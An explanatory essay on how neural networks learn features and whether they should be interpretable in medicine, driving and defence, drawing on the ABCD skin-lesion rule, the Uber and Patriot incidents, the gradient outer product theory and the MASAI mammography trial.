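# Feature learning by neural networks in high-stakes domains, and the case for making the networks interpretable

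## What learned features are, and what interpretability asks of them

A neural network is a computer model with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. People use neural networks to classify photographs, transcribe speech and interpret the signals from a car's sensors, tasks where it is hard to specify in advance which properties of the input matter. A feature is a measurable property of the input that a model uses to reach its output. In feature learning, a neural network forms these features during training, without anyone specifying them. Learned features have no names or descriptions, so the people who rely on an output may not know which properties of the input the network used to reach it.

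A dermoscopic image, which is a magnified picture of a mole or other skin lesion, can serve as an example. The doctor wants to know whether the lesion is malignant. One way to classify the image relies on feature engineering, the design of features by people before anyone trains a model. Dermatologists already have a suitable set in the ABCD rule, which gives points for asymmetry (A), abrupt borders (B), colours (C) and dermoscopic structures (D), meaning patterns such as dots and pigment networks. To score asymmetry, the examiner lays two perpendicular axes over the lesion, in the position that gives the lowest score, and adds a point for each axis across which the halves differ. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* cites a study by Stolz and colleagues in which 96% of melanomas, the deadliest skin cancers, were asymmetric on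 both axes, against 24% of benign lesions. The other scores are simple counts, as *Melanoma and Nevus Skin Lesion Classification* sets out: a point for each of eight border segments that ends abruptly, for each of six colours and for each structure present. A weighted sum gives the Total Dermoscopy Score:

TDS = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D

A score below 4.75 means benign, a score above 5.45 means malignant, and anything between is suspicious. A lesion with A = 2, B = 4, C = 4 and D = 3 scores 6.5 and counts as malignant. With no asymmetry (A = 0), the same lesion would score 3.9 and count as benign. A doctor who doubts the result can see which measurement decided it and measure again.

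The other way starts from the pixels. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on roughly 127,000 images, using only pixels and disease labels. Each image enters the network as 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 268,000 numbers. Layer by layer, the network turns these into 2,048 numbers. The list of numbers that a network produces from an input at some layer is called a representation, and the large part of the network that produces it from raw input is called the backbone. Only one layer follows the backbone. For each of 757 disease classes, it multiplies the 2,048 numbers by weights and adds up the results, then converts the sums into probabilities.

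The last step has much the same form as the ABCD formula, whose terms every dermatologist knows, but the 2,048 numbers in the network's sum are hard to interpret because nobody chose or named them. When Esteva and colleagues plotted the representations of 932 test images in two dimensions, images of the same disease category clustered together. This shows that the numbers carry diagnostic information, but not which properties of the skin they measure.

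The network matched at least 21 dermatologists on images with biopsy-proven diagnoses. Its AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was over 0.91 in each of three tests (0.5 is chance). *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* notes that Esteva and colleagues did not release their data or use a public benchmark, so other researchers could not reproduce the result.

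*A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments* (McGill, Khreis and Radaideh, 2026) tested both methods on the same 1,000 dermoscopic images, half of them showing malignant lesions. A program computed the four ABCD scores and the total, and the best classifier trained on those five numbers reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A small network trained from scratch on the pixels reached 78.5%. The gap probably overstates the weakness of the ABCD rule, because the program measured asymmetry only from the lesion's outline, while the rule also includes asymmetry of colour and structure. Learned features did not always do better. A larger network, with a backbone pretrained on everyday photographs, found only 4% of the malignant lesions after further training on the skin images.

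### What a wrong output costs

A high-stakes domain is a field in which a single wrong output can cause death, injury or comparable harm. Skin cancer diagnosis qualifies because a missed melanoma can be fatal. Esteva and colleagues give an estimated five-year survival rate of over 99% for melanoma detected at its earliest stage and about 14% for melanoma detected at its latest. The small network of McGill and colleagues did better than the measurements but would still have missed about one malignant lesion in seven. A doctor receives the output and must decide whether to take a biopsy or reassure the patient. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor does have time to look at the lesion again or ask a colleague.

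In driving there may be no such time. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the automated driving system had computed. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, held back braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left.

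The car's planning software received these classifications, but the human operator received only the alert. She had been looking down at her phone, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The wrong classifications were only part of the failure, because engineers had also written the rules that discarded the tracking history and delayed the braking. Even an accurate explanation would have been useless to anyone in the driver's seat if it had arrived with the alert.

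In a coalition operation, military partners from several nations share sensors, data and analysis. The recipient may have slightly longer to decide, and may be looking at another nation's aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, gave no response. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider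 picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

People programmed the Patriot's criteria and made them very broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Hand-made features can therefore cause deaths, just as learned ones can. But the RAF board of inquiry could examine the criteria, see that the Tornado's descent had met them, and conclude that they should have been much tighter given the known threat from Iraq. If a network had learned the criteria in training, the board would have found parameters instead of rules.

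### Why accuracy figures might not be enough

*Interpretability of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Tomsett and colleagues, 2017) surveys earlier research on this problem. Its fourteen authors belonged to a US-UK research alliance that included IBM, the defence company BAE, the US Army Research Laboratory and several universities. They observed that networks had come close to human accuracy on images, text, speech and video, but that people still treated them as black boxes that map an input to an output. They thought this inadequate for "mission critical" uses, including medical diagnosis, planning and control. Statistical measures show how uncertain an output is, but trust also depends on how far a person can see how the network works. A network should therefore provide justifications that people can understand.

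According to the survey, interpretability also has several dimensions. People differ in what they can understand, so one interpretation will not serve everyone. An interpretation may refer to the network's internal parameters or to features of the input. In a version for the alliance's meeting that September, Chakraborty and colleagues presented greater visibility as the way to establish trust. Their argument concerns what people need before they trust a machine, but people can trust a machine that does not deserve it. Visibility helps only if what a person sees is true of the network and the person can act on it.

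*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations to a human in understandable terms, which ideally come from expert knowledge of the field in question. In the paper's classification, an explanation can cover a single output or the whole network. It can take the form of logical rules, meanings assigned to parts of the network, scores showing how much each part of the input contributed, or similar examples. The paper claims less for interpretability than the 2017 survey does. It holds that interpretability makes failures easier to detect and their causes easier to find, but does not make a model more reliable or more accurate.

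The remaining dimension is when interpretability enters, and it divides the field. An inherently interpretable network is built to reach its output through stated steps that people can follow. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output produced by a separate method. For the skin image, an inherently interpretable network might first estimate asymmetry and colour, then compute its diagnosis from those estimates alone. A post hoc method might highlight the pixels that seem to have most influenced the output of Esteva and colleagues' finished network.

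A simple formula does not make a model interpretable if its inputs mean nothing to people. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that in image classification a single pixel gives no relevant clue to a model's decision. A weighted sum over 268,000 pixel values would be a simple formula, but nobody could make sense of it. Interpretability for images, sound and sensor data therefore depends heavily on the features.

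### Plausible and faithful explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness has had many names, and the paper notes that the 2017 survey called it, more or less, "accountability".

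*LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example of how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. A model classifies a photograph as a cat, and the explanation cites the whiskers and the tail. This is plausible because cats have both, but the model may have used only texture patterns. In that case, the explanation would mislead anyone trying to predict what the model will do with a picture of a fur coat.

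An explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them, so checking for agreement is not enough. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the data. A second model, meant to explain the first, could therefore reproduce most of its predictions with a rule based on race, which the first model never used. A judge who read that explanation would get a false account of how the first model made its predictions.

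Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model's decision, carry a similar risk. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats a warning by Adebayo and colleagues that some maps look coherent but are unrelated to the decision, for example because they only trace edges. On a skin image, such a map would outline the lesion's border, where a dermatologist expects the evidence to be.

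Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They say that developers' claims that a network is inherently interpretable also have to be verified. They doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and ask for ways to measure how faithful an explanation is. Researchers still have not agreed on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

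### Three views on relying on a network

There are three main views on how people can rely on learned features in high-stakes domains. The first is that people can rely on a network once it has performed well in tests thorough enough to represent the conditions of its use, even if no one understands how it works. The second is that developers should train the most capable network they can and then use post hoc explanations to check its outputs. The third, which Rudin defends, is that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

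Part of the disagreement is over whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni say that accuracy generally falls as interpretability rises, and warn that building interpretability in can harm accuracy. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and holds that even in computer vision, designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. If she is wrong about a particular task, the interpretable network will make more errors on it, which in medicine can include missed cancers.

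The views also differ on how to detect wrong features, which predict the label in the available data but have no valid connection with it. The disagreement is over whether a well-designed test or a post hoc explanation would reveal such a feature, or whether someone has to be able to follow the network's own steps.

Finally, a false explanation can still help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation and would make better decisions with the system, even though the highlighting doesn't show how it reached its answers. But a faithful explanation might not improve a doctor's decisions, so whether interpretability helps people decide has to be measured separately from whether the explanations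 are true.

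## How networks learn features, and where this beats features made by hand

All three views concern networks that have learned their own features. Developers leave this to training because it is hard to write rules that describe raw images, sound and text. If a photograph of a lesion shifts by one pixel, almost every pixel value changes, although the lesion is the same. Brighter light raises all the values. Two people who say the same word produce different sound samples. A rule that flags every radiology report containing the word "cancer" will also flag "no sign of cancer".

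Driving software has to recognize pedestrians in many different patterns of pixels. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) describes how pedestrians differ in pose and clothing, and how other objects hide different parts of their bodies.

The information in an input usually lies in combinations of its values. For example, in a two-pixel image where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, (0, 1) contains an edge and (1, 1) is a flat bright area. The right pixel is bright in both, so its value alone does not reveal the edge, but the difference between the pixels does. A person can easily write that rule, but a rule for detecting pedestrians would have to combine many thousands of pixels.

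### How training forms a feature

A filter can learn to compute the difference between the two pixels without anyone specifying it by hand. Suppose the filter multiplies each pixel by a weight, initially 0, and adds the results. The error is the output minus the target, and the loss is half the squared error. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. For this filter, the gradient is the error times the input. Training then subtracts the gradient times a step size, here 0.5, from the weights.

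- The edge (0, 1) comes first, with target 1. The output is 0, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (0, −1). The weights move to (0, 0.5), and the filter now measures only how bright the right pixel is.
- The flat area (1, 1) follows, with target 0. The output is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The weights move to (−0.25, 0.25).

The filter now gives 0.25 for the edge and 0 for any flat area, bright or dark. If training continues on the same two images, each round moves the filter a quarter of the remaining distance to (−1, 1), which subtracts the left pixel from the right.

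The filter learned to subtract without being programmed to, but people chose the images and targets that determined this feature. Without the flat area, training would have ended at (0, 1), which detects brightness and is correct on the only remaining training example. Training cannot distinguish a valid feature from a wrong one, called a shortcut, unless the two give different outputs on the training data.

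A deep network has many layers, but only the last one has a target output. Backpropagation calculates how the weights in the earlier layers should change. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, describe it as repeatedly adjusting all the weights to bring the output closer to the desired one. In the process, units inside the network come to represent important features of the task.

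The calculation starts at the output and runs backwards. Suppose the filter (−0.25, 0.25) passes its result to a second layer, which multiplies it by a weight of 1. For the edge, the final output is 0.25 and the error is −0.75. The gradient for the second layer's weight is the error times that layer's input, or about −0.19. The gradient for the filter is the error times the second layer's weight times the filter's input, or (0, −0.75). After one step, the second layer's weight is about 1.09, the filter is (−0.25, 0.625) and the output for the edge has risen to 0.68. If the second layer's weight had been −1, the step would have moved the filter in the opposite direction, so the features an early layer learns depend on how later layers use them.

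Between layers, networks apply a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, any stack of layers could compute only a weighted sum of the inputs, which a single layer can already do.

### Convolution, layers and attention

An edge can appear anywhere in an image. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so it has to learn to detect the edge only once. For example, applying the filter (−1, 1) along the strip 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 1 in the result moves with it. Reusing the filter also means the network needs fewer weights. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, while a unit connected to every input value in Esteva and colleagues' skin network would need about 268,000.

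Later layers combine the results of earlier ones. On the strip 0, 1, 1, 0, a filter for rising edges responds at the left end of the bright part, and a filter for falling edges responds at the right end. A unit in the next layer can add the two responses and subtract 1. Its output is positive only if both edges are present and two pixels apart, so it detects a bright bar two pixels wide. Further layers can combine bars into more complex shapes.

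*Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020) describes a trained image network in which layer 2 responds to corners and edges and layer 5 to whole objects. People arrived at these descriptions after training, by looking at the image patches that activated each feature most strongly. The training procedure doesn't require a feature to match anything people have a word for.

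A convolutional filter keeps the same weights after training, whereas attention, the central operation in large language models, computes new weights for each input. In the phrase "no sign of cancer", the network uses parameters learned in training to compare the representation of "cancer" with that of each other word and compute a score for each pair. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then mixes the words' representations in those proportions. If "no" scores 2 and the other two words score 0, "no" receives a weight of about 0.79 and each of the others about 0.11. The new representation of "cancer" contains mostly information from "no", so later layers can treat it differently from "cancer" in a diagnosis.

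Attention also works on images. Wörmann and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that gives more weight to the features of visible body parts when a person is partly hidden. On three sets of test images, it did better than the same detector without attention.

### Learned features against hand-made ones

People used to write the feature extractor of an image recognition system by hand and train only the classifier that came after it. Rosar Kos Lassance quotes an early proposal by Yann LeCun and colleagues to feed the network raw images instead and let backpropagation turn its first layers into a feature extractor. Deep networks became popular much later, after faster graphics processors became available and networks began to win contests. The best-known win came in 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet took first place in the ImageNet contest for classifying photographs. According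 to Rosar Kos Lassance, networks have tended to overtake systems designed by experts as more data has become available.

Speech recognition followed a similar course. Engineers used to cut a recording into short frames, compute the energy in frequency bands spaced to match human hearing, and pass a few numbers per frame to a separate model. Networks learned to find patterns across many frames, and some now start from the raw sound samples. Many still start from the energy in frequency bands, so they combine hand-made and learned features.

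In video, filters can also compare pixels across time. The filter (−1, 1), applied to the same pixel in two successive frames, gives a positive output when the pixel brightens and zero when the scene stays still. Later layers can combine many such outputs to detect a movement, such as a person stepping off a kerb.

Automated cars combine sensors such as cameras, which capture dense detail but don't measure distance directly, and lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distance precisely but at relatively few points. Wörmann and colleagues report that a network trained on both outperformed earlier methods at locating pedestrians at long range. They also describe a comparison in which detectors designed specifically for pedestrians did worse than a carefully trained general-purpose object detector, which had learned from larger collections of images with more people, poses and partly hidden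 bodies. In that comparison, the variety of the training data mattered more than a specialised design.

Learned features have the largest advantage on raw signals. On tables of data, where people have already chosen what to measure, simpler models often do as well.

### Learning features before there are labels

Large labelled collections take a lot of work to build. ImageNet holds over 14 million images, and Holzinger and colleagues note that gathering the data took more than a year of human labour on an online marketplace. They also warn that the specialist labels needed for medical images may be unattainable on a large scale.

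Pretraining reduces the number of expert labels a network needs. Developers first train the network on a large dataset, often for an unrelated task, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller labelled set. In self-supervised pretraining, the training targets come from the data itself. For example, a developer can hide a patch of an eye photograph and train the network to fill it in. To continue a blood vessel across the gap, the network has to represent where vessels run. The same method works for text, with words hidden instead of patches.

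Another self-supervised method, contrastive learning, starts from two altered copies of one image. Training makes their representations similar and pushes the representations of different images apart. If one copy is brighter and slightly shifted, the network has to ignore brightness and position, the differences that make rules about pixels fail. Wörmann and colleagues describe a related method for driving, which brings together the representations of pedestrians who look different and separates them from those of the background.

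After pretraining, the network needs labelled examples mainly to learn how its existing features relate to the diagnosis. If the representation has 2,048 numbers and the backbone stays fixed, a yes-or-no diagnosis requires training only 2,049 parameters (one weight per number and a constant), compared with the millions in the backbone.

The pedestrian detectors improved when developers fine-tuned them in stages, from the largest and most general collection to the smallest, which was closest to the conditions of use. In medicine, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small set of eye photographs from people with diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted the patients' sex at least as well as those in earlier small studies, which had used more training images. But pretraining does not guarantee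 good results, as the larger network in McGill and colleagues' comparison showed.

Pretraining makes it harder to trace where a feature came from. A pretrained network learns many of its features before anyone has posed the medical question, from data that the doctors who use the network may never see.

### A theory of which features training selects

Even when developers know the training procedure exactly, they can't easily predict which features it will produce. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for this, and *Science* published a later version of the work in 2024. They start from a simple test of importance: change an input value slightly and measure how much the output changes. For an input x and a network f, the gradient ∇f(x) lists these sensitivities, one per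 input value. (The gradient in training concerns changes to the weights. This one concerns changes to the input.) The average gradient outer product multiplies every pair of sensitivities and averages the results over n training examples:

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For the filter (−1, 1), the gradient is (−1, 1) for every image, so G has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The 1s on the diagonal mean both pixels matter equally. The −1s mean the pixels have opposite effects on the output, so raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

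The conjecture, which its proposers call an ansatz (an educated guess), links G to a layer's weights W:

WᵀW ∝ Gᵅ

WᵀW describes which combinations of inputs the layer amplifies, and α is a positive power, equal to 1 in the 2022 version. For later layers, the gradient is with respect to the layer's own inputs. The conjecture is that a trained layer amplifies each combination of inputs according to how strongly that combination influences the output.

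Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces. They trained two networks to detect glasses, one with its first layer frozen at its starting values. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the one with a trainable first layer made far fewer errors on new images, and its first-layer weights formed a pattern shaped like glasses. For four other attributes, such as smiling or wearing a necktie, the correlation between WᵀW and G in the first layer was at least 0.97. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. The researchers started the first layer's weights near zero to limit the effect of the random starting values on these correlations.

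In another test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained new networks on only the 2% of pixel values that the first layer had weighted most heavily. Accuracy on new faces rose consistently, which suggests that the discarded pixels had mostly added noise.

They also used G to add feature learning to a kernel machine, a model that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples and does not learn features. The procedure trains the model, computes G, uses it to reweight the inputs, and repeats. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) tested it on 120 tabular datasets in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. Average accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 83.7% for the same kind of model without feature learning. The formula can therefore produce useful features outside a neural network, though the gain on these datasets was small.

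The published version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, extends the claim to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and language models with attention. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*, the researchers say more cautiously that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what to focus on.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) notes that the match is a high correlation rather than exact proportionality, and that its strength depends on the network's design and training. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the match is exact for networks without nonlinear functions, under certain conditions on the starting weights and the training. The power is then α = 1/L for a network with L layers.

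For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample small enough to check by hand. The network replaces each of its two inputs with zero if it is negative, then adds the results. Each unit in the first layer receives one input, so WᵀW has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each affects the output half of the time, and both do a quarter of the time. G therefore has the rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ½), and no positive power of G is proportional to WᵀW. The layer contains two separate features, but G gives extra weight to their sum because they are often active together.

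Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative formula from the way training ends. Developers often add weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. The weights stop changing only when this pull balances the push from the remaining errors, and at that point

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ ∇ℓᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here λ is the strength of the decay, h(xᵢ) is the layer's input for example i, and ∇ℓᵢ measures how the loss on that example changes with the layer's input. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, this formula generally matched the weights more closely than G did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which G was almost uncorrelated with the weights while their formula held. But their formula applies only once training has settled.

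G may be more useful for finding relevant inputs than for describing a network's layers. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that when an output depends on only a few combinations of many inputs, G computed from a fitted kernel machine can identify those combinations while the machine's predictions are still poor. With 100 inputs and a true relationship that involves products of up to four of them, accurate prediction takes on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples. Roughly 100²·⁵, or 100,000, can be enough to find the relevant combinations if the part of the relationship with products of at most two inputs already involves all of them. The proof covers only inputs that take two values, and these figures are meant to show how the number of examples needed grows, not to give exact counts.

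Researchers have also used the method to monitor and steer AI models, as *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) notes. But G can correctly show which inputs matter without showing how the network computes its output from them. For example, one network can subtract the two pixels in its first layer, while another copies both pixels and subtracts them in its second layer. Their outputs are identical for every image, so G is identical too. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) makes this point for a class of networks whose target depends on a single combination of inputs. Every network in this class that fits the target exactly has the same G, whatever its hidden representation.

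### Features that doctors had not named

In the skin example, the network learned to make a diagnosis that dermatologists also make. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict attributes that doctors did not read from the images. The photographs show the back of the eye, including its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The training images came from 284,335 patients in the UK Biobank health study and a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. The results below are for 12,026 other UK Biobank patients, alongside a baseline that predicts the average value for everyone or, for sex and smoking, guesses at random.

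| Attribute | Measure | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | average error | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The results for age and sex are strong, but the result for body mass index is barely better than the baseline. All the test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93, and their network was right for 78.6% of images from an outside source.

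To find out which parts of the eye the networks used, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps for 100 images per attribute and asked three ophthalmologists to mark what each map highlighted, without telling them which attribute it was for. For blood pressure, 98% of the maps highlighted blood vessels, which is medically plausible. For sex, 78% highlighted the optic disc and 71% the vessels. For body mass index, 99% highlighted nothing specific. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained only for this purpose, so they are only indirect evidence of what the main networks computed. They also don't show which property of a highlighted area, such as the optic disc, mattered.

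*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a model that predicted the sex of young adults from hand-measured features, such as the angles of vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, with an AUC of 0.779. The networks' AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97 are much higher, but they come from different populations, which may explain part of the gap.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to discover features that distinguish male from female eyes in photographs of the retina, then taught those features to ophthalmologists. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, an account of the same research, reports that they confirmed five of nine candidate differences on new photographs. Male eyes had longer vessels, more branches, more branching points, a larger area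 covered by vessels in one quarter of the retina and a darker region around the optic disc. Before the lesson, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance and no better than 31 people without expertise. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists improved by a very large margin (2.63 standard deviations).

A rule that networks may use only features people named before training would therefore have prevented the network from leading Delavari and colleagues to the five differences. If people may name features after training, a network can help them find new ones. The five differences are real properties of eyes, but it is still unclear whether the network relies on them, and its accuracy may come partly from other differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, calls the features behind the prediction of sex elusive, even with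 heat maps and measurements.

It is less clear whether requiring named features makes medical predictions worse. Doctors don't need a network to determine a patient's sex, but predicting the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years is more useful. Poplin and colleagues' network did this from the photograph alone with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone and 0.72 for SCORE, a standard risk calculator based on named factors. Adding the network's output to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. The unnamed features therefore showed no benefit beyond the named ones in this test, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed because only 105 patients had such an event.

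A doctor who doubts an ABCD score can measure the features again. When a network's features are unnamed, the doctor can only ask how often the network has been right about similar patients.

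## The view that thorough testing is enough

People who think thorough testing is enough argue that we should judge a network by whether it works, as doctors already judge drugs. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, the evidence that patients got better justified the treatment.

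London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. One trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and it stopped early because those who took them had higher rates of lung cancer and death. London thinks accuracy should come first when knowledge of causes is this patchy. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some benefit that outweighs the missed diagnoses.

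A well-known counterexample is a network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate but transparent model whose weight for asthma they could correct. London replies that the network was right about who dies under usual care, which was the question its data could answer, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care, a task for which nobody had tested it. But someone has to notice that the two questions differ, and in this case people noticed by reading the rules of an interpretable model trained on the same data.

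London sets a demanding standard for testing. He wants developers to test each system on several datasets that reflect real conditions, then compare it with existing care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. He also wants doctors to use it only for the tasks it was tested on, as with the approved uses of a drug. But the comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, whereas a network's input changes with the scanner, its settings and the patients whom doctors refer.

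### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why a good record can justify trust. On their account, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing that the next chemotherapy dose an AI system calculates is right if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether a result is only an artefact of the model, the record of earlier uses, and expert judgement.

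Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations raise the same problem again. If a second algorithm draws a heat map to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the map is accurate, and the second algorithm may be just as hard to inspect. This is a strong argument against relying on post hoc explanations. It has less force against inherently interpretable networks, which don't need a second algorithm, although they suspect that building such networks would defeat the purpose of using AI.

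Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether trust is possible without any transparency. They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that their critics' most prominent worry was about computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

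Even a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to deliberate before acting on a result. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), but still see reasons for fear. The first is that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

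It can also be hard to decide which track record to rely on. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A doctor in Copenhagen therefore could not have relied on the New York record.

External validation, which means testing a model on data from places or sources not used in training, can reveal such differences. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They argue that current explanation techniques can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Their objection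 is to current techniques, so better ones could answer it. Validation can fail too, because it won't expose a shortcut if the new hospital's data contain the same misleading pattern.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, comes close to what London asks for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a convolutional network, so it relies on learned features.

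In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Using the software this way reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

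The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers are often aggressive, and a screening programme that misses more cancers should have more of them. The table combines the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the detection rates in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

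| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
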